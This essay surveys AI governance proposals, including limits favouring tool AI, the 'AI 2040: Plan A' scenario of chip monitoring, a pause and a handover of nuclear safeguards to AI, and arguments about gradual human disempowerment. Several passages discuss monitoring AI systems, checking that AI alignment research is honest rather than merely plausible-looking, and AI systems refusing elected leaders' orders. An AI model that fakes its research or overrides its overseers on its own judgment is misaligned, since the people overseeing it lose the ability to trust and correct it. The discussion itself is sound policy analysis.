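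The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), a podcast episode, discusses how the two pathways could be combined. They would complement each other, because limits on AI would give people time to install defences, and the defences would reduce the damage if the limits failed. Erkers also presented both scenarios at a workshop on life after AGI. One of the organisers concludes in the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. The tool AI scenario tries to avoid AGI, so this is hardly a criticism of it.

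### Agency as part of a good life

Aguirre fears that even a benevolent superintelligence would think, plan and decide for people until they became like spoiled children. Buterin says he wants to preserve human agency, meaning both freedom from interference and the knowledge and resources to shape one's own life. If agency is part of a good life, a world with perfect machine rulers would lack something important even if everyone were healthy and content.

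Many people have this intuition about families. If a woman's parents chose her job, her home and her husband, and always chose better than she would have, we would still think she was missing out. People often feel the same about nations. Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines under American rule, said that he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. He added that Filipinos could always change their own government, however bad it was.

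In Quezon's second remark, agency is a means to good government, and this may be much of why people value it. We have never had rulers who were certain to stay good, so it is hard to know what we would think of them. Someone who would still object to such rulers values agency for its own sake, but has to say how much other people should give up for it.

Forgoing superintelligence could lead to many avoidable deaths. Suppose superintelligence would deliver certain cures in ten years, human scientists with tools would take thirty, and the cures would prevent a third of the world's 60 million deaths a year. The extra twenty years would then mean 400 million more deaths. Hardly anyone would accept that just so that people, rather than machines, made the decisions. Death also ends a person's agency, and extreme poverty leaves people little of it when they must spend hours each day fetching water.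 People who value agency therefore have reasons both to want stronger AI and to fear it.

So the case for tools depends mainly on how dangerous superintelligence is. With the same figures, someone who counted only people alive today should accept the delay if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 5 percentage points (400 million divided by 8.2 billion). Aguirre thinks the risk is far higher than that. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent would need to value agency very highly to agree with him.

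Tools might also do more for the poor than this calculation suggests. Nearly five million children under five die each year, most from causes doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Their families need clinics, clean water and money more than new discoveries.

A ban on superintelligence would not guarantee human agency either. Aguirre expects companies to use weaker AI to manipulate people and capture their attention, and his answer to whether people can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe". He wants the law to require AI assistants to put their users' interests first, as it does for some human advisers.

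### Whether a limit would hold

The main objection, which Buterin himself raises, is that some company or country would cheat. He thinks limits on a technology can work for a time, as they have for nuclear weapons, but that whoever finds deniable ways to advance will eventually get ahead.

Aguirre replies that governments would have little reason to cheat if they understood what they were racing for. He thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, so a race between the United States and China would decide only which country it took over first. He notes that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. This is a weak precedent, because a cloned soldier would take eighteen years to grow up and might be no better than an ordinary recruit. Aguirre concedes that the world has a poor record of stopping great powers from developing technologies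 they badly want. His reply works only if leaders in both countries come to agree that superintelligence can't be controlled.

He replies that AI chips are hard to make and fairly easy to track. Only one company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Governments could require chips to stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. They could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

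Buterin proposes something similar for emergencies. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. If the bodies refused to sign, the world's available computing power would fall by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each signature would apply to every chip at once, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. A central question in "AI 2040: Plan A" is whether the United States and China could verify such an agreement.

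Controls on chips would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites estimates that computing gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year and that the amount of computing image-recognition systems need for the same performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If both trends held for the most advanced AI, a training run that cost $1 billion would cost less than $2 million five years later. Buterin expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now. Both see the limits as a way to gain time, and Aguirre says they might have to get tighter.

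### The proposals in 2026

AI systems have become much more autonomous since early 2025, when Aguirre described autonomy as lagging behind generality and intelligence. By June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could work on a task for at least 16 hours, according to the evaluation group METR. Companies are now close to building the systems he wanted to make them liable for, which combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

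Buterin develops his side of the argument further in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), where he discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. Questions about milestones from the two Foresight scenarios remain open on the forecasting site Metaculus until 2030.

The idea of slowing down has also spread to the AI companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic called on the leading laboratories in June to slow or temporarily pause their most advanced work, a few days after it had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies later signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier",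 after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose companies both recently paused some training.

The signatories asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of frontier AI if necessary. Such a mechanism could help keep AI within the limits Aguirre proposes, but the letter doesn't commit anyone to stopping short of superintelligence.

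## AI 2040: Plan A, a year-by-year scenario from safety researchers

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that proposes a full set of the rules any mechanism for slowing AI would need, including how far to go, who inspects the data centres and what people live on in the meantime. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum credits it to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the announcement post, *AI 2040* (2026), the team recommends Plan A as the least bad plan it knows of, whereas its earlier scenario, AI 2027, was a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the plan.

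The scenario assumes that the US government has exceptional foresight and makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would and other countries try to thwart America when it suits them. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains this rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The team can therefore assume a wise American president, but it has to explain why China would agree to anything. Alexander offers the scenario as a minimum for other proposals to improve on, and says people with a rival AI policy should be able to describe where it leads and why that would be better.

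The rule also makes it hard to separate advice from storytelling. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz recounts a complaint from Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, that readers can't tell which events to aim for and which the team included for realism. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

| Year | Main events in the scenario |
|---|---|
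| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The new president pursues a deal with China |
| 2030 | The deal stops AI systems from rapidly improving AI |
| 2032 | Governments cap the number of robots and AI chips |
| 2033 | The United States starts paying every citizen a dividend |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts, and governments hold it there |
| 2038 | Alignment has become a mature science |
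| 2040 | AI systems take over the final safeguards, and superintelligence follows |

### A deal between rivals

By the late 2020s, alarming new AI systems have convinced US officials that they are losing control. They don't want to slow down alone, because China might overtake them, so the president proposes joint rules. China agrees because its leaders have similar fears and because it is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

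Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They begin by controlling sales of new chips, because the few companies that can design or make advanced ones are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check.

They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments can find many of the others through sales records. The team estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent. The owners move these chips to licensed data centres, where inspectors from the rival country can check the equipment that monitors the chips. That equipment would take another year or two to develop. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026),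 Kokotajlo puts the initial cost at less than $10 billion and thinks monitoring would add at most 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

The team assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden all of the missing 1.5 per cent and is training a military AI. The team calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. That is long enough for the plan to work, but *Plan A by AI 2040*, a 2026 review on the forum LessWrong, warns that the figure depends on guesses about how much computing power a secret project needs.

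The hidden project would also get a lot of help from published research. Under what the team calls "total research transparency", companies have to publish how they train their systems, including the algorithms and alignment techniques, though customers' conversations stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as central to the plan. It gives companies less reason to race for discoveries, because rivals can copy them at once. It also lets outsiders see which values a company is putting into its AI. However, nobody can take back a dangerous algorithm once it is published. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the team's announcement on the Alignment Forum, worries that people could use new techniques to make existing public models much more dangerous.

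Kokotajlo expects the two countries to keep working together after they make a deal. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a shorter version of his interview, he compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials were constantly in touch about who would do what, even while Soviet spies were trying to learn about the atomic bomb. The comparison shows that rivals can work together closely without trusting each other. But the United States and the Soviet Union had a common enemy, and their alliance broke down within a few years of victory, whereas Plan A has to last for at least a decade.

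### Neither too fast nor too slow

The team wants a delay of a decade or two, not a century, partly because agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. During a delay, the hidden chips also keep running, and better hardware and algorithms steadily reduce how much equipment a cheat would need. Alexander adds that a longer wait leaves more time for a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that AI could help prevent.

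From the early 2030s, the United States and China therefore let AI improve under a ceiling on capability that they raise together. Existing companies still train the systems and sell access worldwide. Other countries can join. They follow the rules and receive data centres, access to AI and part of the new wealth, but they get little say. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

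Around 2035 the two governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. By then AI matches or beats the best human experts at almost everything, and companies can run billions of copies. The systems run in guarded data centres, and human monitors and other AI systems check what they do. The team doesn't think such measures could contain a superintelligence, so its plan is to stop before building one.

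### What the pause is for

The AI systems spend much of the pause on alignment research. People have to make sure that the systems are doing this research honestly, and not producing work that only looks useful, before assigning a huge number of them to it. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in ten years, but thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might solve it in a few.

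That workforce nominally does 100 billion years of research every year. Much of this would overlap, though, and some experiments can't start until others have finished, a limit Amodei also expects in biology. Kokotajlo himself isn't sure the research would solve the problem. If it doesn't, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely, but the dangers of waiting too long would then start to grow again.

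In the scenario, the research succeeds, and reliable lie detectors for both AI systems and people arrive in 2037. They make the deal much more stable, because a leader who refuses the test has to explain why. By 2038 developers can write goals directly into an AI system instead of training it and hoping it learns them. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives the lie detectors about a 70 per cent chance of arriving in time. It also notes that an AI that wrongly believed it was aligned would pass the test.

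People also have to decide what the aligned systems should value. Alexander expects each country to give its AI systems its own values, or to let companies and individuals choose. The systems would then settle conflicts by bargaining, in ways people couldn't follow. This avoids a worldwide vote on ethics, but only people with their own AI would be represented in the bargaining.

### The handover in 2040

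Once people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems what the team calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. Politicians keep the "policy layer", so a president could still set taxes, for example. But if somebody attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear strike, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

This protects people from one kind of permanent mistake but makes another possible. An AI that can refuse a usurper can also refuse an elected president, and people would have no force left to overrule it. The boundary between the two layers is also unclear. If voters decided in 2050 that they wanted the missiles back, they would presumably call that a policy, while the AI might treat it as a threat to the safeguards. UniGov, the global body that protects the right to leave in Alexander's older proposal, had much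 the same problem. The team's answer is to hand over control only after the alignment problem is solved, so the plan depends heavily on correctly judging that it has been.

With the safeguards in place, nobody needs to hurry. The AI systems in the story begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover, but Alexander says the team chose that timing for narrative reasons. He would let the AI systems take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure that superintelligence would be safe.

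The standing of the AI systems gets less attention. John Wittle, one of the critics Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, objects that people in the story treat AI systems as adversaries until the handover and never ask what would make humans trustworthy to them. The people in the story do offer misaligned systems deals in return for cooperation. Mowshowitz notes that this could reward misaligned systems more than aligned ones, but he considers such details fixable. They may be harder to fix if the systems have interests of their own, because the plan relies on billions of them working through the 2030s on terms they did not choose.

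### Life on the dividend

The slowdown would feel extremely fast to anyone living through it. US output grows by slightly more than 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039. By 2036 or 2037, only about 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, compared with about 60 per cent of adults today.

Governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year, partly to keep the peace. If the United States grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), and China might decide to fight before it fell that far behind. So each country agrees to let its stock of robots and AI chips at most quadruple each year, and companies trade permits within that cap. In 2032 the American cap allows 80 million robots, or about one for every four people, and a permit for a single robot costs roughly $200,000. AI-run industry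 also has to stay in special economic zones that foreign inspectors can visit. Alexander notes that this also keeps 200-storey factories away from people's homes.

People who lose their jobs live on the citizen's dividend. Kokotajlo expects them to feel incredibly wealthy, because AI and robots make nearly everything cheaply, and robots have built new apartment buildings for anyone who wants a nice home. Diseases that are fatal today can be cured.

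Kokotajlo is much less sure about everything else. He expects today's political factions to disappear and new ideologies to replace many existing ones, with AI systems supplying a lot of the ideas. People would still think at their usual speed, but they would get advice from assistants that think a hundred times faster. He calls the period "bewildering and scary", and possibly good if governments choose well. The scenario covers in detail how inspectors will count chips, but he doesn't describe a typical day during this period, such as a day in 2037 for an accountant who lost her job in 2034.

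The scenario also relies on AI advice to explain why voters make such good choices. AI forecasters build up a record of being right, so politicians and the public start to trust them about which policies will work. That could happen, but people often ignore good forecasts they dislike, and a forecast can't determine how much of the new wealth a country should share.

### How a dividend could rise 64-fold

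According to Alexander, the dividend begins at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for deflation. That is a 64-fold increase in two years. An economy that doubles every year would grow only fourfold in that time, so the remaining factor of 16 must come from something else.

Giving citizens a larger share of the economy could not easily raise the dividend that much. Paying everyone $1.6 million in 2035 would require output per head of at least $1.6 million. Under the cap, output per head in 2033 would then have been at least $400,000, four or five times the present American level. The dividend would have started at no more than 6 per cent of output in 2033, and would have to take all of output by 2035 to reach $1.6 million.

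The way the government calculates the dividend probably explains more. It pegs the payment to computing power, because the prices of most other goods are collapsing. If computing power quadrupled each year, as the cap allows, a fixed share of it would grow 16-fold in two years. The actual increase would probably be closer to tenfold, because the team's supplement, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), has the world's stock of computing power growing about fivefold a year until 2033 and then no more than doubling.

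The adjustment for deflation could account for the rest. The computing power in an ordinary phone would have cost millions of dollars in 1990, but a phone adds far less than that to its owner's wealth today. Economists who measure growth usually give a product less weight as it gets cheaper. An economy can therefore double by their measure while the value of what a household buys, at the old prices, rises by much more. Alexander doesn't show the steps between the two figures, so this is only a possible way to reconcile them.

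If the scenario is right, the dividend would buy huge amounts of whatever robots can make, but not much more of anything scarce, such as a house on the bay, because everyone would have the same $1.6 million to bid for it.

The published figures don't all match, either. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives the dividend as $45,000 in 2032, which is both earlier and higher than Alexander's starting point. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports projected growth of 50 per cent for 2032, and says that critics dispute how quickly AI would spread through the economy. (One footnote in the scenario has world output growing by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. As a reader pointed out below the announcement, the team must have meant 200-fold, which works out at about 70 per cent a year.)

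The plan could still work with much slower growth. *Plan A by AI 2040* projects economic growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year. Even at 30 per cent, an economy grows more than sixfold in seven years, so a dividend that started at $25,000 and kept its share of output would be worth more than $150,000 by 2040.

### Who gets the galaxies

The team moved its ideas about space from the main story to an Epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement. Alexander says the team worried that discussing which kind of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

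In the Epilogue, superintelligent advisers solve whatever philosophical problems can be solved, and people divide the reachable universe. Each person receives tickets to about one ten-billionth of it and may sell them. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, that is two galaxies each. Under one plan, a tenth of all resources goes to people who have behaved altruistically. Some rights apply everywhere, including freedom from slavery and torture.

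These rights supply the universal rules that any division of space needs, but they are difficult to define. The supplement concedes that superintelligent AI might have to reflect for some time before it could define torture, since nobody has worked out exactly which experiences are bad. Enforcing the rights could be even harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might be so distant that they would not find out for millions of years, far too late to punish anyone. It proposes sending superintelligent surveillance with every probe, so that the law could be enforced wherever settlers go.

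Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* argued about what people would do with their shares of the universe. One was unhappy about giving large parts of it to religious fundamentalists. Another replied that mutual tolerance has worked better than religious war, and that dogmas rarely last more than a few hundred years. That reply relies on history from before AI. A third commenter noted that a believer could tell an AI assistant to keep him faithful forever, and that others might copy him to prove their devotion.

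A member of the team replied to some of these comments that, in practice, people should leave most such questions to the AI systems. The team filled in the details only to show what a solution could look like. This is reasonable, but it means that Plan A's most complete picture of a final outcome is an illustration, while the team's recommendation is a process in which people make AI wise and trustworthy and then take its advice.

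### Tradable claims and permanent inequality

The Epilogue accepts that wealthy people could end up controlling much of space, because they can buy other people's tickets with assets on Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objects that this would turn one decade's distribution of wealth into a permanent class system. The post still says humanity would be lucky to get the future in Plan A, which it puts among the best 5 per cent of likely outcomes.

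The argument is that a second mansion adds little to anyone's life, but a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If people can live for as long as they have energy to run their minds, the owner of a thousand galaxies will live roughly a thousand times longer than the owner of one. The post also predicts that the prospect of permanent ranks will make people reckless beforehand. Anyone who believes that AGI will fix their rank permanently has a reason to grab what they can before it arrives, and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains.

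Alexander had made light of such fears in an earlier essay, Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thought that even if a few oligarchs captured everything, some would give part of it away, so the worst-off might each own a terraformed moon. That is far more than most people have now, but a moon's owner would be safe only as long as the owners of galaxies couldn't take it. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that they would take it, perhaps legally, because property gives people power and the rich can pay for the laws they want. In Plan A, the AI systems that hold the final safeguards would have to prevent this.

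Another commenter, on the Alignment Forum, doubts that most people would sell, because giving everyone two galaxies creates far more wealth than all the money on Earth could buy. But a shortage of buyers' money would lower the price without necessarily stopping the sale. People who care mostly about family and home get little from a distant galaxy, and many might accept a low offer. The LessWrong post compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy.

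The post suggests barring people from selling, pledging or leasing the shares. People in the United States already can't sell their organs or their Social Security benefits. The supplement considers only a waiting period before people may sell, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

A total ban on sales would rule out useful bargains like the one between settlers and maximisers. The main thing to prevent is someone selling their share at age 40 and regretting it at age 40,000. A long waiting period would help, and so would a rule that people may sell most of their share but must keep some of it.

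The other remedy is to leave most of space unallocated. The post proposes dividing the first 1,000 light-years now and letting later generations decide on each further shell of the same thickness. If matter were spread evenly, the shell between 9,000 and 10,000 light-years away would hold 271 times as much as the first ball (10³ − 9³ = 271), so nearly everything would remain unallocated. The supplement similarly proposes dividing 10 per cent of resources at once, another 10 per cent after a century and another after a millennium. If a round goes badly, people can change the rules before the next.

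But the winners of early rounds would have more resources to win later ones. A commenter also says that people could easily cheat by copying themselves before the next division. The author replies that the law could count all copies as one person. That would work for exact copies, but children designed to agree with everything their parents say would be a harder case.

Both remedies assume that property rights will survive. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* cites the opposite view from *On owning galaxies*, that only a lack of imagination could lead anyone to expect to trade OpenAI shares for galaxies. If that is right, a fair division on paper would protect nobody. A more hopeful comment is that redistribution may become popular. People often defend inequality as a reward for work, or accept it because they hope to get rich, and neither reason would make much sense once AI did all the work.

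### A longer pause, or fewer chips

The team thinks something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

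The scenario outlines four other plans. In Plan B, America sabotages its rivals to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. Plan D is a straight race. Plan S shuts down almost all AI research for as long as necessary.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers Plan S, though he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He expects people who work on alignment with AI help to converge on wrong answers and proceed anyway. At most, he hopes Plan A would alarm leaders enough to make them switch to Plan S. The team is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks the agreement would be less stable, because voters would have less reason to support it without a growing dividend, and a hidden project would gain more from cheating if everyone else had stopped.

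Tom Davidson's critique, published by Forethought, focuses on what would happen if the deal collapsed. Plan A slows software progress but lets companies keep building chips. He estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The team estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks (5² = 25). In 2040 it would take less than a day (5⁴ = 625).

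The team's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival can destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending a signal. If either side cheats, both lose the computing power they have added since the deal.

Davidson doubts that leaders would retaliate. A country that avoids nuclear war keeps its cities. But a Chinese leader who caught America cheating could keep China's data centres only by not retaliating, and would probably be tempted to join the race instead. Retaliation would also mean destroying most of the economy, because the cheat could quickly rebuild unless chip factories and robots were destroyed too. As a fix, he considers letting AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. He also worries that China, which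 would have caught up by then, might win the race that followed.

Davidson would rather hold back the chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. The drawbacks are that secret projects can steal algorithms more easily than hardware, and that more efficient systems may reason in ways people can't read. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall. His best argument is that governments could start with few chips and add more later, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that the whole economy depended on. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* would go further by reducing the number of chip factories and banning research into better chips, so that any later race would begin slowly.

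*Plan A by AI 2040* questions how much speed matters. The danger of an intelligence explosion also depends on how well people understand alignment when it starts, and under Plan A they would understand it better each year. No one knows whether that better understanding would outweigh a 600-fold acceleration.

### Whether the politics are believable

Kyle Corbitt, another critic in Mowshowitz's survey, finds the technology plausible but says "the politics feel quite naive". He can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because America could easily bomb data centres there. Mowshowitz replies that agreements often look impossible until both sides suddenly need one.

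The terms of the deal could be a bigger obstacle than the sites. Several critics argue that China would never sign an agreement that kept it behind, while America would insist on staying ahead. Plan A partly avoids this conflict by letting China catch up. But an American president would then have to give up a lead that voters have been told for years is vital, in return for safety from a danger many of them don't believe in. The scenario assumes that America acts wisely, including in this decision, so it offers little evidence that a real president would agree to the deal.

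A comment below the AI Futures Project's announcement raises a possibility that the team left out. If the public hates AI companies and officials believe that superintelligence is dangerous, the government may take the companies over. America has wartime laws it could use, and it once went as far as banning alcohol. A politician could explain nationalisation in one sentence, which would make it easier to campaign on than Plan A, which has more than a dozen supplements. But nationalisation could lead to the concentration of power that Plan A tries to avoid.

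Ramez Naam would object to the plan even if it worked. He accepts that the team means to prevent authoritarianism, but considers its restrictions on chips and computing "profoundly authoritarian" and contrary to the spirit of the US constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Mowshowitz answers that rules on the use of computing power are very different from twentieth-century dictatorships, and that Naam offers no other plan for a world with superintelligence. Naam might reply that he doesn't need one, because he doubts that AI could improve itself as fast as the team fears. If he is right, governments would be accepting foreign inspectors and strict controls on industry for very little benefit.

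Buterin thinks this disagreement about the pace of AI explains most of the others. If AI is a normal technology, he would side with the critics. If superintelligence is coming by 2030, he thinks Plan A is naive but every other option is "naive squared". He doesn't know which is true, so he suggests that the two camps agree now on a list of warning signs, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of them appeared by a certain date, the sceptics would become much more open to a slowdown. Both sides could accept this today, because each expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doesn't see who could make such a promise binding, since AI developers have already rushed past several warning signs once regarded as obvious.

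## Whether a good arrangement would last once human labour is not needed

Unemployment above 25 per cent, one of the warning signs that Buterin suggests, could also weaken people's influence over their governments. A government that depends on its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whoever is in office. In Bostrom's solved world, and in the later years of Plan A, governments would no longer have that reason. Some researchers doubt that any society could then stay good for people for long, while others expect wealth, law or AI systems to protect them.

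### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but more because these systems cannot run without human work. The paper says we overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society that could run without human work.

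In the United States, about 60 per cent of output goes to workers as pay, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. People's wages give cafés a reason to open where people want coffee. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and companies sell to whoever still has money, which increasingly means other companies and their AI systems. This can happen even if no manager wants it, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses orders to one that doesn't. Governments also tax and regulate human workers far more than AI systems. And young people have less reason to spend years learning a trade that AI may take over, so fewer skilled people are left to compete with it.

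States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxes, so they have a reason to educate workers. They also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces waiting for them didn't shoot. AI systems could bring in the revenue, patrol the streets and detect a protest before it began. They could also draft laws too complicated for citizens to understand without AI help. Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

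In a less familiar argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competitors for people's attention and loyalty. Until now an idea has needed living people to spread it, which limited how much it could harm the group that held it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, shrank from several thousand members in nineteenth-century America to a handful today. If AI systems write the books, recommend them and discuss them with one another, a doctrine could keep spreading even if it ruined everyone who adopted it. An early and mostly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Journalists and users wrote so much about it that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring it out in models from other companies.

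People might hope to use one of these systems to repair another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone who has lost a job, as Plan A does with its citizen's dividend. The payments replace the lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it for income, so it could threaten to cut off its critics. The government also depends on the companies' profits, which gives it a reason to do them favours. Voters who object have to organise using AI assistants run by the same companies. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The state takes over the job of keeping the economy good for people just as its own reasons to do so are weakening.

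Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

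The milder outcome is easy to mistake for success because people could have long lives, large incomes and a vote, which is most of what the developers promise.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that nearly all the feedback in this story pushes in one direction. People lose their jobs, their influence and eventually their culture without seriously resisting. He thinks this treats technology as if it developed by its own logic. People act on what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. He therefore suggests that the biggest disruption, which he calls a "social singularity", may come before advanced AI does, from conflict over its expected arrival.

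He is surely right that people would resist, but whether they would win depends on when they start. A general strike can stop an economy only while employers still need workers. Kulveit and colleagues also reply that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, so opposition would weaken even as people had better reasons to resist.

### Living on AI as some states live on oil

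Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a more economic version of the argument in their essay series The Intelligence Curse. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with plenty of oil or minerals to do worse than their neighbours. A government that gets its money from these resources has little financial reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their money from AI to invest little in people for the same reason.

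Their best comparison is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

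The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the two rulers faced. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman during a rebellion, and he built clinics and roads while his army fought the rebels. People who live under an autocrat with advanced AI could therefore be worse off, because the ruler no longer needs to win their loyalty with clinics if cameras and drones can stop any uprising.

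Norway is the hopeful case, with an oil fund of more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. But it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. They conclude that democracies have to strengthen their institutions before AI replaces workers, because it may be too late afterwards.

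The analogy has weaknesses. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and the Congo, two of the series' examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. *The Resource Curse*, an introduction to a collection of studies, describes two decades of evidence as often contradictory and stresses that the curse depends on conditions. AI also differs from oil because a rival can make a company's model worthless by building a better one. Strong competition could pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices, but only those who still have an income would benefit. Drago and Laine argue that AI is worse than oil in one respect, because oil runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop its people's skills, while AI keeps improving.

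They propose watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies, which in 2022 was 11.5 per cent for the average rich country in the OECD. They would take a rise towards the share that oil states get from oil, about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, as a sign that the curse is taking hold. But Norway treats its citizens very well, so the figure measures a government's temptation to neglect people, not whether it does so.

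A weak state could be as dangerous as one that no longer needs its people. Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that a free society has to stay in a narrow corridor between a despotic state and an absent one. AGI could push it out of that corridor by giving the government much better surveillance, or by giving private groups so much power that the government loses its authority. Measures against one danger can therefore increase the other.

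Drago and Laine propose safety technology that doesn't centralise power, AI tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and stronger democratic institutions. In the long run, they want every person to have AI that serves that person. If Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, is right about human labour, the tools for workers could only delay the problem.

### Carlsmith's locusts

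In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) says that biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. He doesn't think this settles much, because people's values can direct work that others do. Parents can hire a security guard who is far stronger than they are to protect their children. In the same way, AI systems could earn the money and fight the wars while people chose the goals.

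This partly answers the concern about gradual disempowerment, provided the guard stays loyal. But Carlsmith worries that good values might lose even if every guard stayed loyal.

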